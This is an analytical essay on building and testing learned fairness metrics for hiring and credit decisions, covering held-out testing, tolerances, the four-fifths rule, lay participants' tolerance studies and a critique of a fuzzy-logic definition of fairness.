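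Ratings alone are a poor guide to which inputs matter, even with many raters. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people 14 pairs of defendants with similar criminal records, one classified as low-risk and the other as high-risk. Some participants saw only the records, and others also saw the defendants' race, age or sex. Participants rated the difference in classification as fair in 54 per cent of cases with the records alone, 56 per cent with race, 58 per cent with age and 54 per cent with sex. The differences between these percentages were not statistically significant, even with 3,276 ratings.

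The reasons people wrote down were more informative than their ratings. Of the 66 comments that mentioned age, 62 per cent used it to defend the different treatment, often because a younger person has more time to commit crimes. Of the 13 that mentioned race, 85 per cent dismissed it and called the treatment unfair. Nguyen and colleagues recommend, partly on legal grounds, that a measure of similarity take account of age and sex but not race. The ratings alone would have given an organiser no basis for choosing which of these attributes to include.

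A second restriction is that the function must be monotonic, meaning that the score may never fall when 1 − prule or cv rises and the other stays the same. This rules out the formula that rewarded a firm for rejecting every woman. For the weighted sum, it means that neither weight may be negative. Most raters would accept that a firm cannot become less discriminatory by selecting fewer women and the same number of men. They may be less sure that, at the same prule, a larger cv is always at least as bad, so the organiser should ask them.

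If they agree, the labels also limit the scores of unrated lists. The hiring firm's first list has a 1 − prule of 0.4 and a cv of 0.2. It is at least as bad on both measures as the case with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, labelled 0.2, and no worse on either than the case with rates of 0.5 and 0.25, labelled 0.4. Any monotonic function that matches the labels, even a network with 257 adjustable numbers, must therefore score the list between 0.2 and 0.4. For the firm with 10 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women, the same reasoning gives only a range of 0 to 0.4.

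The organiser can use these ranges to choose what to ask next. A firm that selects 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women could score anywhere from 0.4 to 1, so a label for that list would be more useful than another label near the firm's first list. Ilvento's method similarly splits only ranges whose ends are still far apart. The organiser could also fit several plausible functions and ask about the list on which they differ most. For the firm with ten men and five women, the weighted sum and the exact formula differ by 58 points, and one rating would probably rule out one of them. But labels are useful only for lists that the firm might produce.

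### How much a held-out test can prove

Cases chosen because the model was uncertain about them are unusually difficult, so they make a poor test. The organiser should set aside a random sample of the lists that the firm is likely to produce, and not use them until the measure is final. Anyone who tries ten functions on these lists and keeps the best has in effect trained on them.

The sample also has to be large. Suppose the measure comes close enough to the panel's label, by a standard the stakeholders set, on all six held-out lists. A measure that really failed on 39 per cent of lists would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all six. To rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the organiser would need 59 held-out lists with no failures. A small firm may never collect that many, and should then describe its measure as a rough guide.

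Testing a measure on new lists does not show whether it predicts new people's judgements. In Wang and colleagues' study, the same 20 participants rated both the defendants used for fitting and the 60 held out for testing. If the firm wants to say that its measure reflects the views of applicants in general, it should fit the measure to some applicants' ratings and test it on other applicants' ratings.

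The firm should also report each score with an interval. For its first list, the weighted sum gives 0.26. Under the usual assumption of independent, normally distributed errors, a 95 per cent interval for the panel's own rating runs from 0 to about 0.54. The interval is so wide because only four of the five labels can be used to estimate two weights and the error. The fifth case has equal selection rates, so it always scores 0 and gives no information about the error. With 18 informative labels and the same scatter, the interval would extend only about 0.14 on either side of the score. The range from 0.2 to 0.4 is narrower, but it is based on the assumption that every label is exact, and people may well give different numbers when they rate the same list twice.

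### When a developer aims at the score

A held-out test estimates the measure's error on lists from ordinary use. Once a developer tries to lower the score, the lists are no longer ordinary. Suppose she trains 100 versions of the screening program, all of which the panel would rate at 0.3, and the measure's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 100 scores will be about 0.17. If she picks that version, even in good faith, she picks the one whose panel rating the measure underestimates most.

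Under the exact formula, a program that adjusts itself to reduce the score could sometimes do so by rejecting every woman. The weighted sum does not allow that, but it has other weaknesses. A firm that selects half the men and a quarter of the women scores 0.32. If it cut its intake to 10 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women, it would score 0.17, although women's chances would still be half of men's. The panel might agree that this is less discriminatory, but nobody asked them about such a list. The developer could also reach 0 by selecting unqualified women, because neither input includes qualifications.

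Optimising a learned measure can work. Olson and colleagues trained programs to be fair according to their estimated metric, then checked them against the true one, and the two scores never differed by more than 1 per cent. But they knew the correct form of the metric and had an enormous number of answers, so their estimate had few errors for the training to exploit. A firm with five labels, or even 18, should expect many more errors.

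Keeping the formula secret would make it harder to exploit, but applicants could no longer know the standard in advance. The firm can instead publish the formula and withhold some of the test lists. Before it adopts a new program, it should also have the panel rate lists that the program produced, without telling them the measure's scores. If the panel gives 0.3 where the measure gives 0.17, the organiser can add the new labels and refit the measure. The developer's next version will then exploit any remaining errors, so the firm needs new ratings each time it changes the program.

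## How much deviation is acceptable, and who decides

A firm that uses a fitted measure needs two limits. The first is on fit deviation, and sets how far the measure may stray from the panel's labels before the organiser has to improve it. The second is the tolerance, the amount of measured discrimination that a program may show and still pass. The firm has to get both right, because a measure that matches every label does little to protect applicants if every program scoring below 0.9 passes, and neither does a strict tolerance if the measure gives 0.1 to lists that the panel would rate at 0.5.

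In the worked example by Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, stakeholders accept or refuse each deviation without setting a limit beforehand, and the example includes no rule for telling harmless deviations from serious ones. The size of a deviation is a poor guide to how serious it is.

### Small misses that change the verdict

If the tolerance is 0.3, a list that the panel labels 0.33 and the measure scores at 0.28 passes when it should fail, even though the error is only 0.05. A list labelled 0.6 and scored at 0.5 correctly fails, despite an error twice as large.

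The same thing happens with the weighted sum fitted earlier to five labels. Its two largest misses were 4 points, on a list labelled 0.2, and 8 points, on a list labelled 0.4:

| Tolerance | Label 0.2, score 0.24 | Label 0.4, score 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fails either way | Fails either way |
| 0.22 | Fails but should pass | Fails either way |
| 0.3 | Passes either way | Fails either way |
| 0.35 | Passes either way | Passes but should fail |

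At a tolerance of 0.22, only the smaller deviation changes a verdict, and at 0.35, only the larger one does. Stakeholders can't tell which deviations matter until they know the tolerance, so they should set it first.

The two wrong verdicts in the table also harm different people. Failing a list that should pass makes the firm investigate a program needlessly, while passing a list that should fail harms the applicants. A limit on the size of deviations treats these errors as equal, which managers may find reasonable but applicants may not.

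Errors can also fall mostly on one group. Suppose the panel thinks a gap is worse when women lose, and gives 0.4 to a list with 16 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women selected, but 0.3 to the same list with the sexes swapped. Prule and cv are the same for both lists, so a measure fitted to them returns about 0.35 for each. Each result is off by only 5 points, and the two errors average to zero. But if the panel rates other lists in the same way, the measure will underestimate discrimination whenever women lose and overestimate it whenever men do. The organiser can detect this by averaging the signed deviations separately for each kind of list.

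### Fixing the limits in advance

People who have already seen the results know which limit would give them the verdict they want. Refusing a deviation means paying for more labels or another workshop, so a firm keen to launch its program has a reason to accept one. An applicant who wants the firm to drop the program has a reason to refuse even a harmless deviation. An organiser who fits one measure after another will probably find one that the panel accepts, even if only because its members want to finish.

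The hiring firm could write down its limits before the organiser compares any scores with labels, then apply them to lists not used in the fitting. It might require the measure and the panel to agree on pass or fail for 19 lists in 20, and allow no score to fall more than 0.1 below the panel's label. The raters should choose these figures, since they know what a change of 0.1 means to them, but they will need a statistician's advice on how much their ratings vary. A limit of 0.02 makes no sense if the same person's answers vary by 0.1 from one week to the next.

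If a limit turns out to be a bad choice, the panel can change it, but it should record the old limit and the reason for the change. The organiser should then test the measure against the new limit on fresh lists.

The firm can also avoid relying on the measure for scores close to the tolerance, where a small error could change the result. If the tolerance is 0.3 and the measure rarely misses by more than 0.05, the firm can pass lists that score below 0.25, fail those above 0.35, and ask the panel to rate the rest. With only five labels, however, the 95 per cent interval for the firm's first list ran from 0 to about 0.54. With a zone that wide, the firm would have to send nearly every list back to the panel, so it wouldn't yet have a usable measure.

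### The four-fifths rule

A developer can take a tolerance from US employment practice instead of asking stakeholders for one. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

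The rule is a rough guide for enforcement and does not define discrimination. Under the same guidelines, a smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. For example, the hiring firm's numbers are so small that selecting one more woman would raise its ratio from 0.6 to exactly 0.8, which meets the threshold.

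The guidelines are losing their official standing. After the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to them from the rules for hiring federal employees, but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. NT Lakis reports that the change took effect on 31 July.

The EEOC's plan to withdraw its own version of the guidelines was still awaiting White House review in Law360's last report, so the guidelines apparently remain in effect at that agency. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that dates in such plans are goals rather than deadlines. The EEOC has also proposed to stop requiring employers to keep records that allow an analysis of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, an employer could not compute the ratio. Some states and cities, by contrast, require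 bias audits of automated hiring tools.

### Why 80 per cent does not carry over

Even if the guidelines survived, they would set a tolerance only for selection rates in employment. Developers have used the figure much more widely. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos give the example of Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing software, whose online version recommends a 20 per cent threshold.

A ratio test that works for selection rates can give contradictory results for error rates. Suppose a program wrongly flags 1 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women. The ratio of these false positive rates is 0.5, which fails a four-fifths test. But the same decisions correctly clear 99 per cent of men and 98 per cent of women, and the ratio of those rates is 0.99, which passes. The four-fifths rule works in hiring because the guidelines specify which rate to use.

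The four-fifths rule also does not correspond to a fixed difference between selection rates. If the higher rate is p, the rule permits a gap of up to 0.2p, which is 20 percentage points when p is 1, 10 points when p is 0.5 and 1 point when p is 0.05. A developer who permits a 20-point gap at every selection rate would pass a firm that selects 20 per cent of men and no women.

For the same reason, no single tolerance on a fitted measure reproduces the rule. At exactly four-fifths, 1 − prule is 0.2 and cv is 0.2p, so the weighted sum of 0.27(1 − prule) + 0.74cv comes to

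0.054 + 0.148p

This ranges from just over 0.05 when the firm selects very few people to 0.20 when it selects everyone in the favoured group. A firm that adopted a tolerance of 0.2 because "20 per cent is the legal standard" would confuse a point on its panel's rating scale with a ratio of selection rates.

### How much people say they would tolerate

Two of the studies in which Glasgow and Fujitsu researchers let lay people choose metrics for a credit model also asked for tolerances. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues asked each of the 18 participants for the largest difference between groups that they would still call fair, and applied the answer to every group metric. The mean was 9.28 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.51 and a range from 0 to 30:

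| Tolerance in percentage points | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a bank adopted the mean as its limit, the limit would be too lax for nine of the 18 people. A limit of 5 points would be too lax for three of them, and a limit of 20 points would be too lax for 16. Only a limit of 0 would be strict enough for everybody, but 16 people were willing to accept more than that. One of them explained that "absolute perfection in fairness and accuracy is unattainable".

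Participants also set tolerances for subgroups, such as young women, and for individual fairness. The mean tolerance for subgroups was 13 points. In Luo and colleagues' table, only seven people were more lenient for subgroups, while ten kept the same figure and one was stricter, although the paper reports that people tended to be more lenient. Leniency makes statistical sense because the program reported the largest gap between any two subgroups, and the largest of several gaps will usually exceed a single gap even if the model treats everyone alike. For individual fairness, participants wanted a score of at least 92.44 per cent on average, and four insisted on 100.

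In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues asked for a separate tolerance each time a participant matched a metric with a characteristic. The averages for the commonest pairs were low:

| Characteristic | Metric | Average tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Counterfactual fairness | 6.00% |
| Having a registered telephone | Counterfactual fairness | 4.75% |
| Number of dependents | Conditional statistical parity | 3.50% |
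| Foreign-worker status | Equalized odds | 3.20% |

Each average comes from only three to six people. For the metrics that participants devised, tolerances ranged from 0.5 to 40 per cent. The percentages don't all measure the same thing. A tolerance of 6 per cent for counterfactual fairness allows the prediction to change for up to 12 applicants in 200 when their recorded age is changed, whereas a tolerance of 3.2 per cent for equalized odds limits the gap between two groups' rates.

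Both papers conclude that people are stricter than the law, which they take to permit a 20 per cent deviation. But they compare differences with a ratio. A tolerance of 9.28 points is stricter than the four-fifths rule only if the higher selection rate is above 46 per cent (0.0928/0.2). Below that it is more lenient, and it would allow a bank to approve 9 per cent of men and no women. The participants may well have been stricter in this case, since most people in the German Credit data have good credit and a model trained on it will approve most of them. The four-fifths rule doesn't cover counterfactual fairness, so people's tolerance for deviations from it can't be compared with the rule.

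The way the researchers asked may also have influenced the answers. In *EARN Fairness*, participants set the tolerance with a slider while the screen showed the model's results, and dots turned from red to green as metrics came within the limit. Participants could therefore choose a limit to make the model pass or fail. In the later study, the researcher asked for "the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept". The word "unfairness" may have encouraged people to choose a low limit, and the question didn't include any drawback of a stricter limit, such as less accurate predictions. People might give a different number if they had to choose between a gap of 3 points with more bad loans and a gap of 6 points with fewer.

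A tolerance in percentage points is also far harder for a small firm to meet, because chance produces larger gaps in small groups. If the hiring firm selected each of its 20 men and 10 women by tossing a fair coin, the gap in selection rates would exceed 9.28 points about 70 per cent of the time. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it would almost never do so. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos mention that a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if chance alone were at work, could serve as a candidate measure, so that stakeholders decide what level of confidence they need. This would be a fairer test for the small firm, but a large firm could fail it over a gap too small for any rater to care about.

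### Deriving a tolerance from fuzzy logic

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos think people should be able to explain a tolerance rather than copy it. They try to derive one from the definition of fairness, using two truth values. The first, e, measures how true it is that there is discrimination, and can come from a fitted measure. The second, s, measures how true it is that one encounters members of the group in question.

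They take bias to mean that discrimination goes with membership of a group and that one actually encounters members of that group. They allow several exact definitions, but prove that none gives a higher value than the plain conjunction "there is discrimination, and one encounters the group", which they call worst-case bias. A program with no worst-case bias therefore has no bias under any of the other definitions. Fairness is the strong negation of bias, which is the truth value of "bias implies a falsehood".

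The result depends on which of the three fuzzy logics described earlier supplies the rule for "and". Łukasiewicz logic adds the values and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. Gödel logic takes the lower value, and Product logic multiplies them. Strong negation also differs between the logics. In Łukasiewicz logic, it is 1 minus the value, so a program can be partly fair. In Gödel and Product logic, it is 1 if the bias is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise.

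In the worked example, the network puts discrimination at 19 per cent, and the group makes up 5 per cent of the population:

| Logic | Worst-case bias when e = 0.19 and s = 0.05 | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0.19 + 0.05 − 1, 0) = 0 | 1 |
| Gödel | min(0.19, 0.05) = 0.05 | 0 |
| Product | 0.19 × 0.05 = 0.0095 | 0 |

The same program is completely fair in one logic and completely unfair in the other two, Gödel and Product, which allow no deviation. With cv as the measure, a firm that selects 100 of 200 men and 99 of 200 women has an e of 0.005 and is unfair in both.

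Stakeholders are supposed to choose the logic by answering a question about how much truth is lost when several uncertain statements must all hold. If five statements are each 80 per cent true, their conjunction is completely false in Łukasiewicz logic, because each statement takes away 20 points. In Gödel logic it is still 80 per cent true, because a conjunction is as true as its least true statement. In Product logic it is 33 per cent true, and some truth remains however many such statements one adds.

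Few people who answer this question will realise that their answer decides whether a hiring program passes. Even the worked example wrongly uses Gödel logic, although its imaginary stakeholders want to preserve a kernel of truth, which Krasanakis and Papadopoulos elsewhere give as the reason for choosing Product logic. An organiser using this method should show people the verdict that each of the three answers leads to.

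The choice of logic also matters if the firm computes e from selection rates instead of fitting it to ratings. The hiring firm's rates of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.2 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.4 in Product logic, as explained earlier. Gödel logic gives 1 minus the lower rate, or 0.7. Two equal rates of 0.5 would still give 0.5, and the firm could reach 0 only by selecting everybody. The Gödel formula makes more sense for a property such as accuracy, where the firm can at least aim for a perfect score for both groups.

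A firm can add a tolerance to Product logic with an extra condition that cancels the bias whenever e falls below a chosen value. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest justifying that value as numerical imprecision, meaning that the measure can't reliably detect anything smaller. That might support ignoring a gap of 0.001, but not an easily detectable gap of 0.2.

### Less protection for smaller groups

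In Łukasiewicz logic, the tolerance follows directly from the definition. Worst-case bias is 0 as long as e + s − 1 is at most 0, so a program is fully fair when

e ≤ 1 − s

The tolerance is therefore the truth value of not encountering the group. For example, a tolerance of 20 per cent requires an s of 80 per cent. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos think an organiser can explain this idea to stakeholders.

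If s is a group's share of the population, as in the worked example, the definition permits discrimination of up to 95 per cent against a minority that makes up 5 per cent of the population. A firm could select every applicant from the majority and one in 20 from the minority and still count as fair. In the case of the Roma schoolchildren, by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a lower threshold of disparity because the group was a minority.

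The other two logics avoid this result only by failing everyone. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos concede that a yes-or-no verdict hides a great deal, and suggest that developers use the degree of bias while they improve a program and judge fairness at the end. But the bias in either logic cannot exceed s. In Gödel logic, the bias against a 5 per cent minority is 0.05 whether e is 0.06 or 1. If stakeholders decided to accept any bias up to 0.05, every treatment of this minority would pass.

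Testing the majority as well would help in Łukasiewicz logic. For the other 95 per cent of the population, s is 0.95 and the tolerance is 5 per cent, and the gap between the two groups is the same whichever one is tested. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos define fairness towards several groups as fairness towards all of them at once, so a program with an e of 0.19 would no longer be fully fair. But the minority's protection would then depend on a test meant for the majority. Women and men, at about half the population each, would still get a tolerance of 50 per cent.

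Krasanakis and Papadopoulos anticipate this objection and argue that s need not be a population share. What "encountering" means depends on the setting, and stakeholders can negotiate the value of s or supply it in a questionnaire. For example, s could represent the social separation between a group and everyone else. An isolated minority might then have an s of 0.9, which would give a tolerance of 10 per cent.

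The reply removes the alarming result, but also most of what the derivation was supposed to provide. Suppose "encountering" means that at least one member of the 5 per cent minority applies. With 30 applicants, the chance of this is 79 per cent, which leaves a tolerance of 21 per cent. With 100 applicants, the tolerance drops to 0.6 per cent. Both readings are natural, and the logic provides no way to choose among these two readings and a population share. Since the tolerance is always 1 − s, people who negotiate s are in effect negotiating the tolerance.

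Stakeholders might as well discuss the acceptable gap directly, because a question about s could easily mislead them. When Luo and colleagues asked 18 participants in *EARN Fairness* for the largest gap they would accept, the most lenient said 30 points, which corresponds to an s of 0.7. The mean answer corresponds to an s of about 0.91. Someone who mistook s for the proportion of women in the population would answer 0.5 and so agree to a gap of 50 points, far more than any participant accepted.

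### A clause that excused everything

The worked example also includes a condition for business necessity, because an employer may have a good reason for a practice that affects groups differently. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos give business necessity a truth value b, which a hiring policy sets at 10 per cent. They then count discrimination as bias only if necessity and encountering the group do not together imply discrimination.

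In Gödel logic the calculation has four steps:

1. Necessity and encountering the group are both true to the degree min(0.10, 0.05) = 0.05.
2. "This implies discrimination" is completely true, because 0.05 is less than 0.19 and an implication holds fully when its conclusion is at least as true as its premise.
3. The clause requires the implication to be false, so the clause has a truth value of 0.
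4. Bias is min(0.19, 0.05, 0) = 0, and fairness is 1.

The program that Gödel logic had called completely unfair is now completely fair. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos notice that any necessity above 0 has this effect, however much discrimination the network measures. They call the clause highly contentious and present it as a warning to examine such definitions critically. (Their text gives the necessity as 30 per cent and their formula as 10, but for this reason it makes no difference.)

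The fault is more serious than they suggest. With a necessity of 0, the premise in step 1 is completely false. A false premise implies anything, so the implication is again fully true and the clause again cancels the bias. An employer with no business reason therefore passes too. Product and Łukasiewicz logic give the same result, so every program counts as fair under the definition, whatever the values of e, s and b. An organiser could have found this quickly by testing the definition on a firm that selects every man and no woman.

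A clause that does what they intended could count discrimination as bias only to the degree 1 − b, where b is the degree of necessity. In Łukasiewicz logic, this makes the tolerance 1 − s + b. With an s of 0.9, a necessity of 0.1 raises the tolerance from 10 to 20 per cent. But whoever sets b can excuse any gap by setting it high enough, and in the worked example the writer of the hiring policy sets it. In a US disparate-impact case, by contrast, the employer has to prove the necessity. The firm would do better to measure discrimination without the clause and argue its reasons openly when a program exceeds the tolerance.

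### Asking for the tolerance directly

If the hiring firm alone chose the limit, it could pick one that its program already meets, however good the measure is. A program that scores 0.32 passes if the limit is 0.35. Applicants might set the limit too strictly, since they don't bear the losses from less accurate selection. The participants in both credit studies were potential borrowers, and no lender had to use their figures. Agreeing on a metric wouldn't settle the limit either. The three teams in *EARN Fairness* negotiated which metrics to use, but the task did not require them to agree on a limit.

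The panel could set the tolerance using the lists it has already rated. After the last round of ratings, the organiser would show each list again and ask whether a firm should be allowed to keep using a program that produces it. This question needs to be separate because the original ratings concern only how much discrimination people see. Raters would not have to name the percentage of unfairness they would accept, because each person's answers imply a tolerance between the highest score they accept and the lowest they reject. If a rater accepts the lists that score 0.17 and 0.24 but rejects the one that scores 0.32, her tolerance lies between 0.24 and 0.32.

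The organiser could show panel members what the firm would have to give up to reduce each gap, for instance how many fewer qualified people it would hire. Showing this to only half the panel would let the organiser measure how much it changes people's answers. Managers and applicants should answer separately, and the firm should publish both sets of answers with the limit it adopts, so that anyone can see which group, if any, wanted a stricter one.

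Some raters' answers may not follow the scores. A rater might accept a list that scores 0.32 because the job requires a licence that fewer women hold, and reject one that scores 0.24 because the firm gave no reason for the gap. No single tolerance can represent that view, and imposing one would treat the rater's reasons as errors. The firm could use the score to decide which programs need an explanation, and have people judge the explanation.
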